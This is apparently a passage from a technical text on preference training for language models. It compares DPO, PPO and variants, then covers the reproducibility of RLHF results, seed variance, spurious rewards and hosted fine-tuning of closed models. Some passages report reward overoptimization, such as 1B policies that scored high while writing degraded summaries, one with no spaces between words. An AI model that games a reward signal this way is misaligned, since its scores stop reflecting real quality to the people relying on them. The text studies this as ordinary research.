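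This is the reward model's loss from the first section, with $\beta$ times an answer's log ratio as its score.

In the bread example, the labeler preferred answer A to answer B. If training has made A 2.7 times as likely as it is under the reference model and divided B's probability by 2.7, the log ratios are +1 and −1, and their difference is 2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implied probability that people prefer A is $\sigma(0.2) = 0.55$. The policy's odds of writing A instead of B have risen more than sevenfold, but the loss has only fallen from 0.69 to 0.60. The gradient for a pair is scaled by one minus the implied probability, which has fallen from 0.50 to 0.45.

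An implied probability of 0.95 would take a difference of about 29, which over two answers of 100 tokens each is a change of only about 0.15 in each token's log-probability. If a pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling however large the difference gets. The final policy therefore depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on $\beta$. A variant, IPO, replaces the loss with the squared distance between the difference and a target of $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, and the loss rises if the difference exceeds it.

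### What DPO removes and what it leaves

DPO needs no value model or reward model, which cuts memory from 252 GB to 126 GB in the earlier example with 7-billion-weight networks. It also doesn't sample answers during training, so there is no training-inference mismatch.

Label noise affects DPO much as it affects a reward model, because both use the same loss. Randomly flipped labels shrink the ideal difference in log ratios, and the policy learns biases that labelers share directly from the data. DPO is also prone to overoptimization.

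Rafailov and colleagues assume that the reference model generated the answers in each pair. Public datasets often contain answers from other models, and for those datasets the researchers first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios. In the bread example, the loss is 0.60 whether the log ratios are +1 and −1 or −3 and −5. In the second case, the policy produces A, the answer the labeler preferred, only a twentieth as often as the reference model does, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared.

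*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example with three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only preference label ranks the first answer above the second. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss, even though it usually writes the third answer, which the reference model never writes. The RL objective rules this policy out because its KL penalty applies to every answer the policy might write. A real language model gives every answer some probability, but the DPO loss still depends only on the probabilities of answers in the dataset.

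*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement" and finds that it can be severe when the two answers are similar. The same weights produce both answers, so an update that makes one less likely can easily make the other less likely too. In one experiment, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes".

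DPO can make a model less safe. One experiment used DPO to train models on pairs of answers to unsafe prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and training was supposed to make the better refusal more likely than the worse one. But the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### Longer answers and stale data

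Policies trained with DPO tend to write longer answers. This is partly because people prefer longer answers, but the loss may also contribute, because an answer's log ratio is a sum over its tokens. If each token's log-probability rises by 0.02, the log ratio rises by 2 for a 100-token answer and by 10 for a 500-token one. The same reduction in loss therefore takes a smaller change per token when the preferred answer is long.

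SimPO, another variant, averages over tokens instead. It also drops the reference model and requires a margin $\gamma$ between the two answers:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w|x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l|x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) combines corrections for bad labels, overoptimization and length. The combined method had a higher length-adjusted win rate than versions with only one of the corrections.

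A fixed dataset also becomes less relevant as the policy changes. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of a mismatch between the model and the data using SafeRLHF, a dataset of comparisons about safety and helpfulness. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
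| Four rounds of DPO on the model's own new answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

In the iterative version, a reward model labeled the policy's new answers in each round. Training on these answers nearly eliminated unsafe output, but the model remained much less helpful than the one trained with PPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also cites work in which relying too heavily on the policy's own answers destabilized training.

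### DPO and PPO in 2024

Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on chat, using Llama-2-7B and Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%.

The gaps were larger on programming, where tests of the code supplied a verifiable reward. With five attempts per problem, a 34-billion-weight model solved 44.4% of introductory problems after PPO, 34.2% after iterative DPO and 38.6% after supervised fine-tuning alone. On harder competition problems, it solved 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning alone. After ordinary DPO, it solved none of these harder problems and often produced meaningless code. With a 7-billion-weight model, however, PPO did no better than supervised fine-tuning on the introductory problems.

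PPO's success on code depended on tuning. The first version, with a batch size of 64, solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems. Normalizing the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised the share solved to 44.4%. A team that stopped at the first version would have concluded that iterative DPO was far better.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues found a much smaller difference. They used both methods to train a 13-billion-parameter model on each of the same five preference datasets, then tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, and its lead on individual datasets ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 points. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points on safety came almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot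 Arena 2023, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3.

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, so a team with a limited budget would probably gain more by trying another dataset than by switching to PPO.

### Online DPO

The main disadvantage of ordinary DPO may be its fixed data rather than its loss. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a Llama model with 8 billion weights by changing how often the weights used to write answers were updated. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers. Online DPO updated the weights at every step, and semi-online DPO updated them only every few steps.

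For chat, a reward model scored the answers, and the best and worst formed a pair. For mathematics, an automatic check supplied the labels.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) | Math500 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
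| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

GPT-4 judged the chat answers for AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4o judged those for Arena-Hard. Online DPO and GRPO scored similarly on mathematics, and their ranking on chat depended on the benchmark and the judge. Both clearly outperformed offline DPO. This is good evidence that training on answers newly sampled from the model matters more than the choice between these two losses, though it comes from a single starting model.

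Online DPO gives up much of DPO's simplicity because it brings back sampling, and for chat it also needs a reward model or some other source of labels. The policy can exploit that reward model, and its chat answers did grow longer during training. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore corrected for length when choosing which checkpoint to keep. Training only on chat also lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0.

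Lanchantin and colleagues also often saw DPO runs suddenly diverge. For chat, semi-online DPO was too unstable when the sampling weights were up to 100 steps old. On mathematics, answers sometimes became very short when the reference model stayed fixed. Increasing epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimizer, made divergence less common. Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients plus epsilon, so with a tiny epsilon, even gradients that are mostly noise can cause full-sized updates. Likelihood displacement was less of a problem, since the preferred answers' probabilities did not fall much in the mathematics runs.

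Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, ran 17 algorithms on a 2-billion-weight Gemma model, in more than 3,500 runs. Their DPO was also an online version. These are the win rates against the supervised model, according to a larger judge model:

| Method | Reddit summaries | Helpful and harmless chat |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
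| PPO | 58% | 59% |

Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so its margin of error is about 6 or 7 points. That is enough to explain the differences among the top three methods but probably not PPO's deficit. The judge was right only about 70% of the time, which adds uncertainty. Spangher and colleagues tried three values for each of three settings per algorithm. For PPO, they varied the learning rate, the KL weight and the sampling temperature, but not the batch size, which had made such a difference in Xu and colleagues' experiments. The result is therefore better evidence that PPO is hard to tune than that a well-tuned PPO performs worse.

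### Whether the variants help

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared 20 versions of DPO on school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and five seeds for each. None was significantly better than ordinary DPO, and SimPO was 11.5 points worse. However, the test could only detect large differences. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO but missed the strict significance threshold Li used to correct for the number of comparisons.

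At the same size, a GRPO-style method reached 58.0% accuracy, supervised fine-tuning 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. With 7 billion weights, the order of the offline methods reversed, with SimPO at 85.8%, DPO at 83.9% and supervised fine-tuning at 76.4%. Li did not report online RL at that size. Some of these gaps reflect formatting, because answers counted only if they were in the expected format. On harder mathematics problems, five of the methods scored within 0.6 points of each other at 1.5 billion weights. A ranking from one model size and task may therefore not hold for another size or task.

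Results on chat are also close. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several variants. On AlpacaEval 2, its own method won 25.15% of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 24.60%. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so this gap could easily be chance. The lead on Arena-Hard was larger, at 3.7 points. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) recommends SimPO as the default for most teams. It recommends PPO when the preference data cover too few kinds of answers and the team can afford four to eight times the training cost. Li's results suggest testing SimPO at the intended model size first.

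### Sensitivity to the seed

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much DPO's results vary between seeds. They used survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans chose different answers, and varied the share of training examples that gave the Democratic answer from 0% to 100%. The agreement score counts only the model's answers that matched one of the two majorities. It is 1 if all of those were the Democratic answer and 0 if all were the Republican one. The table gives the typical standard deviation of this score across three seeds.

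| Training path | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

SFT followed by DPO varied less than SFT alone on all three models, possibly in part because the DPO stage used a learning rate 40 times lower. GRPO used the same learning rate as DPO but varied far more on two of the models, perhaps because it samples new answers during training. Ending with DPO doesn't guarantee consistent results, though, since GRPO followed by DPO varied the most on Llama and OLMo and the least on Qwen. The questions were multiple-choice, so the differences may not carry over to open-ended chat.

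DPO can give consistent results that still exaggerate an imbalance in its training data. When 60% of the examples in the DPO stage gave the Democratic answer, Llama's agreement score was 0.75. The DPO loss helps explain this. If 60% of labels favor one of two answers that start out equally likely, the ideal DPO policy at $\beta = 0.1$ produces the majority answer about 58 times as often as the other. Supervised fine-tuning also amplified the imbalance, which this calculation doesn't explain. The two training paths that ended with GRPO amplified it least.

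DPO was also poor at removing a preference the model had already learned. With evenly split labels, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy keeps the reference model's relative preference between the two answers. So in the experiments, DPO on balanced data left the model's existing slant almost unchanged, and correcting a strong slant required a clear majority of opposing examples. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data removed the slant regardless of its initial strength.

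## What it takes to reproduce a published result

Unlike a team that reruns its own experiment and changes only the seed, a team that tries to reproduce someone else's run usually changes several things without knowing it, because papers leave out much of what the outcome depends on. If the new result is different, it is hard to tell whether the original finding was wrong.

### Rerunning, rebuilding and trying another model

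The easiest test is to rerun the released code on the released data. This shows whether the published numbers came from those files, but it also repeats any bugs in them. Rebuilding the system from the paper tests whether the paper includes every detail that affects the result. Trying the method on a different model tests whether the effect depends on the model the researchers used.

A result can hold up when another team repeats the experiment but not when the model changes. For example, training with random rewards raised the mathematics scores of one family of models in more than one team's experiments, but did little for other families.

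Even an exact rerun rarely produces identical weights, because rounding depends on the processor and the software. A fair test is whether the new result falls within the range that different random seeds would produce, but many papers don't report that range.

### What papers leave out

Labels are the hardest part of RLHF to replace. A team without the original labels has to hire its own labelers, and with agreement rates of 63% to 77%, a second group would produce a noticeably different dataset. The team also needs the original instructions, including any informal guidance. Stiennon and colleagues answered their labelers' questions in a chat room, and a paper can hardly include all of those answers.

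Papers often report the final settings without the search that led to them. Suppose a team tries 20 settings that are equally good, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the 20 will score about 1.9 points above the true average, and anyone who copies that setting should expect to score about that much lower. Similarly, if half of all runs collapse and the paper describes one that worked, a replicator who tries once has an even chance of concluding that the method doesn't work.

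Software versions are another common omission, and they can matter as much as the settings do.

### OpenAI's 2020 summarization system, rebuilt

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the Reddit summarization system of Stiennon and colleagues. They chose it because summaries are short, quick to train on and easier to judge than general chat. They also had more material than most replicators, since OpenAI had released the comparison data, some of its code and a trained model with 1.3 billion weights.

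Huang and colleagues used the open-weight Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, so they were both rebuilding OpenAI's system and testing it on new models. OpenAI had searched for good settings separately at each stage, but they used a single learning rate, $3\times10^{-6}$, for all three stages and all three sizes. They trained each model with four random seeds and published the weights and logs, including those from failed runs.

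Huang and colleagues' paper lists more than 20 details that a replicator has to get right. One is how to mark the end of a summary. Training software handles many summaries at once, so it fills out the shorter ones with a padding token, which it leaves out of the loss. Many projects use the same token for padding and for the end of a text. The software then leaves the real end token out of the loss too, and the model doesn't learn to stop. Huang and colleagues avoided this by giving padding its own token.

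They also turned off dropout, a technique that disables a random part of the network on each training pass. With dropout on, the same weights might give a token a probability of 0.50 on one pass and 0.40 on the next. The PPO ratio would then be 0.8, which is the usual clip limit, even though the policy hadn't changed. The KL penalty would be noisy for the same reason.

The reward model outputs a number at every token, but its training loss uses only the number at the end token, so the others have no meaning. In one example, the number is 0.65 at the end token and −1.83 two tokens earlier. Code that reads the score from the wrong token would give a decent summary a bad score without producing an error message.

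In the rebuilt system, the policy always samples 53 tokens, and the software cuts the text at the first end token. A summary with no end token has no valid score from the reward model, so the software gives it a fixed score of −1, which also discourages long summaries. Huang and colleagues had to infer this rule from the fact that OpenAI's released model always finished its summaries within the length limit, and from a similar rule in an earlier OpenAI project.

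Giving unfinished summaries a score of −1 penalizes them only if finished summaries usually score higher. Huang and colleagues therefore shifted the reward model's scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0, as OpenAI had done. Even so, their largest reward model gave two finished summaries from the 1B supervised model scores of −3.4 and −4.0. A policy that wrote summaries like these would get a higher reward by leaving them unfinished.

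Some details are ambiguous even when the paper includes them. The reward model's new output layer starts with random weights. The 2020 paper gives their distribution as $\mathcal{N}(0,\,1/(d+1))$, where $d$ is the number of values that represent each token, while the code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$ in place of $1/(d+1)$. Huang and colleagues call the paper's version a typo, but the two agree if the paper's number is a variance and the code's is a standard deviation. With $d = 2{,}048$, a replicator who mistook the variance for a standard deviation would start with weights 45 times too small.

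OpenAI trained its policy on a million rollouts, but the dataset has only 116,722 training prompts. Huang and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had reused the prompts, so they went through the set about 8.6 times, reshuffling it each time.

Reward whitening, an optional detail, divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. In a direct test, it made the summaries shorter and lowered how often the judge preferred them, but summaries of the same length did about equally well with or without it. A team that compared only overall win rates might think whitening had reduced quality.

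### What the rebuilt models did

Larger reward models were more accurate on held-out human comparisons, as in OpenAI's study.

| | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy on the worst batch of labels | 50.8% | 58.8% | 63.4% |
| Accuracy on the best batch of labels | 77.1% | 75.7% | 77.1% |
| Agreement with GPT-3.5 | about 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

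The 1B reward model did no better than chance on one batch and quite well on another. The held-out comparisons cover 241 different pairings of summary sources, while the training comparisons cover only 47, which means many of the test summaries were unlike anything in training. Someone who tested the same reward model on different batches could report a very different accuracy.

Poor documentation can mislead even careful replicators. Each held-out comparison has a confidence code from 1 to 9, and Huang and colleagues were puzzled that their reward models did well when confidence was very low. These are the 6.9B model's accuracies:

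| Code | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.5% | 71.8% | 67.4% | 58.9% | 58.1% | 65.5% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

The pattern is nearly symmetrical and there is no code 5, so the scale probably runs from certainty about one summary to certainty about the other. If so, a 1 means high confidence, which would resolve the puzzle.

GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from the best 6.9B PPO policy to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8B and 6.9B policies also outperformed OpenAI's released model. PPO made the summaries longer, which may have led GPT-3.5 to favor them, but they still beat the supervised model's summaries at every length. This is good evidence that OpenAI's main finding, that RLHF works better with larger models, holds when reproduced with different models. The 80% isn't comparable with OpenAI's figures, which came from human judges.

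Two of the 1B runs went badly wrong. Their KL divergence from the supervised model reached about 50 and 85, and the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. One policy had learned to omit the spaces between words. Yet these runs had higher rewards than the others, even after the KL penalty, so a replicator who looked only at the reward would have picked the two worst policies. At $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty for a KL of 85 is 4.25 points, so the reward model must have greatly overrated these summaries.

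Huang and colleagues also trained DPO models on the same comparisons in the same order. The rewards implied by DPO predicted the held-out labels less accurately than the ordinary reward models did, at all three sizes and with all four seeds. One possible reason is that a reward model can change an answer's score through its last layer alone, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens.

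### How much the seed matters

A worrying recent result on seeds comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

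The weak run failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so formatting probably explains some of the drop. Other behavior was stable, and the typical length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. A 6.9-point effect on accuracy also held up because it came from comparing 15 separately trained models.

RL with verifiable rewards has shown much less variation:

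- Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models to solve programming problems with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation was at most about 0.5 points with 32 billion weights and 0.7 to 1.0 with 7 billion.
- *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.6 points on mathematics. Its own method beat GRPO by between 1.9 and 2.4 points with every seed at both model sizes.
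- In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains models to locate items on a screen, scores from three seeds differed by 0.4 to 0.9 points.

However, three runs give only a very rough estimate of the spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but they calculate that the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. By the same calculation, the true value for a measured 0.5 could be as high as 3.1.

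What the seed controls also matters. In *WinDOM*, it chose the 8,000 training prompts, their order and the sampled answers, but every run started from the same fine-tuned model, so the runs leave out any variation from earlier stages. A full RLHF pipeline also has a supervised stage and a reward model, each with its own seed. Two of the four 1B runs of Huang and colleagues failed, which suggests that it isn't safe to assume a one-point spread for a full pipeline.

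How many seeds a comparison needs depends on the spread. Verma uses a standard formula for the number of runs per method:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ is the true difference between the methods. This many runs give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

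| Standard deviation between seeds | To detect 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 points | 63 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 points | 393 | 99 | 44 | 16 |

The smallest run counts are too low, because a team would have to estimate the spread from those same few runs. Verma measured a standard deviation of about 5 points, so establishing a 2-point gain would take 99 runs per method.

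Repeating runs takes a lot of computing time when models are large. In one run, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues used 256 GPUs for 44 hours to train a model with 32 billion weights, which comes to about 11,000 GPU-hours. Detecting a 1-point difference between two methods at that scale would take four runs of each, or about 90,000 GPU-hours, even if the standard deviation between runs were only 0.5 points.

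A result from a single seed can overstate a method's benefit even when the method does help. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant, Cue-GRPO, on a mathematics competition. The table shows Cue-GRPO's lead in percentage points.

| Seed | One attempt per problem | At least one success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.1 | +3.4 |
| 42 (the main experiment) | +1.0 | +4.4 |
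| 123 | −0.5 | +2.3 |

The variant leads with every seed when given 256 attempts, though by less than the main experiment suggests, but with one attempt it leads only with the main experiment's seed. Similarly, the new method in *QLPO* (2026) was 0.3 to 0.4 points more accurate than GRPO, which is less than the variation between seeds, but it shortened answers by 27% on one model and 49% on another. A replication would probably find the shorter answers again but not the higher accuracy.

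### Evaluations and software that change

Some of the variation comes from the test instead of the training. The AIME mathematics competition has 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. Verma puts the margin of error for a model that solves about half of them at 18 points. In Verma's project, a single-seed result had suggested that training with 16-bit weights beat training with 4-bit weights by 6.7 points on AIME. Evaluation with four seeds gave averages of 50.0% for 16-bit and 52.5% for 4-bit, so Verma withdrew the claim. Another chapter of the same book contradicts this account, saying that the retracted claim was that the two were equal in quality.

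Changing how a model generates its answers can reverse a result, even when its weights stay the same. One of Verma's models gained 16.7 points from RL when it always chose the most likely token, but lost 23.6 points when it could write out its reasoning first. A separate search agent averaged 30.8% on one 500-question evaluation and 23.1% on another that was supposed to measure the same thing, and Verma has not found out why.

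Software updates can also break a result. To speed up sampling, Verma used a small draft model that proposed tokens for the main model to accept or reject. The main model accepted about 28% of them at first, but only 0.05% when the same two models ran on a later version of the sampling software, with no error message. Verma can't be sure that the update caused the drop, because the exact launch command for the first run is lost. In another case, the developers of a library for compressing weights stopped maintaining it, and it no longer worked with current versions of other software.

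*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that scores on reasoning benchmarks shifted with the seed, prompt, sampling settings, hardware and software, and that reported gains often rested on unclear comparisons. Anyone reproducing a result therefore needs the evaluation code, the exact prompts and the version of every library, as well as the trained weights.

### Rewards that carried no information

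A result can depend heavily on the choice of model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics. Correct rewards raised its score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 29.1 percentage points, random rewards raised it by 21.4, and rewarding wrong answers raised it by about 24.

Other teams have seen similar effects on Qwen models, though researchers disagree about the cause. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that random rewards helped the same model but did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), rewarding wrong answers improved the newer Qwen3-8B, while the performance of Llama and OLMo-2 models stayed low.

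Shao and colleagues' explanation starts with Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to reason by writing code. The model can't run the code, but its answers are more accurate when it writes code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an article by a co-author, reports that the share of answers using code rose from about 65% to over 90% during training with uninformative rewards. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the rise to GRPO's clipping.

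Suppose the clip range is 0.2 and a token has a probability of 0.9. Updates that lower the probability lose their gradient below 0.72, but updates that raise it can never reach the upper limit of 1.08. A token with a probability of 0.1 has limits in both directions, at 0.08 and 0.12. Random rewards push each token up as often as down, so clipping leaves a net push towards tokens that were already likely. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested a much simpler problem with two equally good choices, and found that GRPO drifted towards the choice that was more likely at the start, while plain REINFORCE did not.

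Wu and colleagues think the model's training data included the MATH-500 test problems. They gave it the first 60% of each problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. On a benchmark published after the model, it completed none of the problems. They then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards improved the model on these, random rewards made training unstable without reliable gains, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged it.

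This is strong evidence of contamination, but it is less conclusive about why random rewards work. Besides being new, the problems differ from MATH-500 in that they involve long calculations with many decimal places. Random rewards might fail on them because the model has no useful existing behavior to reinforce. The memory test in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* also gave a weaker result for Qwen3-8B than for the older model.

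A third explanation is that strong models in general can benefit from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites evidence that the clipping bias is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) suggests that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. Results differed sharply depending on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied the tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The instruction contained no problem to solve, but it could bring out abilities the model already had. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

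Whatever the cause, when a new method improves Qwen's score on MATH-500, the gain may come from the choice of model and benchmark. *Mirage or Method?* lists other claims that need the same scrutiny, such as the claim that training on one example works as well as training on a whole dataset. Replicators should try at least one other model family, use problems written after the model's release, and repeat the training with random rewards. Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran the random-reward test when they later applied RL to their Greek model. The share of answers that missed the requested format fell from 24% to 2.5% with real rewards but hardly changed with random ones, which makes it much more likely that the reward caused the improvement.

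### Gains over a weak baseline

A reported gain also depends on how well the researchers measured the starting model. Suppose a model solves 50% of problems with a poor prompt and 70% with a good one, and a version trained with RL solves 72%. Researchers who used the poor prompt for the starting model would report a gain of 22 points, though a better prompt alone would produce 20 of them.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores that seven popular RL papers reported for their starting models with official results and standardized evaluations. Most of the reported scores were too low. In several cases, the trained model was worse than the starting model under a proper evaluation. Better prompts, the recommended sampling temperature or more careful reading of the model's answers could have produced much of the reported improvement without changing any weights.

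The random-reward result is also sensitive to the prompt. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a meaningless prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as the 21.4 points gained from training with random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format, which wraps each question in standard text, substantially lowered the same model's score. RL then mostly returned the score to the level the model had already reached without the format.

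A replicator should reproduce the starting model's score before training anything. If a better prompt raises that score most of the way to the trained model's, the original comparison was unfair, and even a perfect rerun of the training would only repeat it. The replicator should tune the starting model's prompt and sampling settings as much as the trained model's.

### What open recipes make repeatable

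Some developers release nearly everything a replicator needs. *Tulu 3* (2024) starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 models and covers supervised fine-tuning, preference training and RL. Its developers published the training data, the training and evaluation code, the recipe, the final weights and intermediate checkpoints. A team can therefore repeat one stage from the same starting point as the original and tell whether a difference comes from that stage or an earlier one. But the release does not include Llama's pretraining data, so nobody outside Meta can search that data for test problems.

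*OLMo* (2024) also made its pretraining public. The first release included the full text corpus, training code, logged metrics, more than 500 checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps, and tools that show which text the model saw at each step. With such a model, a researcher can look up whether a test problem was in the training data. Wu and colleagues had to infer this for Qwen from how well the model completed the problems.

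Researchers now regularly use later OLMo models for comparison, including in the random-reward experiments. Huang and colleagues used Pythia in a similar way. They released their code and weights, which let other teams study the two failed 1B runs directly. That would have been impossible if they had reported only their best policy.

A new team following an open recipe can reuse published labels, but to find out whether the result depends on who did the labeling, it has to hire people and write instructions for them. It also needs enough processors to train with several random seeds. Even with an open recipe, the evaluation may depend on a closed model. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as their judge, so nobody can repeat their win rates exactly once OpenAI withdraws the version they used.

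## What outsiders can fine-tune in closed models

OpenAI and Anthropic have never released the weights of GPT-4 or Claude, so outsiders can train these models only through hosted fine-tuning, in which the provider trains a private copy on a customer's data and keeps the weights. Some hosted fine-tuning was available for these models in 2025, but as of December 2026 almost none is. No public service has ever offered the full RLHF pipeline for either model.

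### Levels of access

An RLHF team has to sample answers, score them, compare the policy's token probabilities with the reference model's, and update the weights. A provider can allow some of these steps without the others.

| Access to the model | What it allows | What RLHF still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Sampling answers for people to compare, and training a separate reward model on their choices | A way to change the policy |
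| Token probabilities | Measuring how likely the model was to write its answers | A way to change the policy |
| Hosted supervised tuning | Training the model to imitate chosen answers | A way to learn from rejected answers |
| Hosted preference tuning | Training on preference pairs, as in DPO | A reward, and new answers during training |
| Hosted RL | Training against a grader that the customer writes | Control of the algorithm, the KL penalty and the starting model |
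| Weights | Every step | Only labels, software and processors |

Providers don't always add these in order, so a customer may be able to tune a model without ever seeing its token probabilities.

Outsiders need only a closed model's text output to collect preference labels. A team could ask the model why bread rises, have people compare its answers, and train an open-weight reward model on their choices. The team could then score any answer and pick the best of several, but it couldn't use the scores to train the closed model.

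The KL penalty depends on token probabilities. Without them, an outsider can only estimate an answer's probability by counting how often it comes up. That works for one-word answers, since one with a true frequency of 20% will turn up about 20 times in 100 samples, give or take 8. But a particular 100-token answer may have a probability far below one in a billion, so it will probably never appear twice.

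OpenAI and Anthropic both reduced this kind of access in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, provides no token probabilities and doesn't let customers set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature and two related settings among the controls the company removed from its interface in October.

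A team can reproduce part of the RL stage with hosted supervised tuning. It samples 16 answers to each prompt, keeps the one its own reward model scores highest, and tunes the closed model on the kept answers. A policy that exactly matched this best-of-16 selection would have a KL divergence of at most $\log 16 - 15/16 \approx 1.8$ from the original, so the team would need several rounds of sampling and tuning to move much further. The method discards the other 15 answers to each prompt.

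### What customers control

Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes how hosted tuning works for OpenAI models on Foundry, Microsoft's cloud platform for AI. The customer uploads at least 10 examples, though Microsoft suggests starting with 50 good ones. For supervised tuning, the customer can choose the batch size, the number of passes over the data, the learning rate and the seed.

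Microsoft trains with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them:

$$W' = W + BA$$

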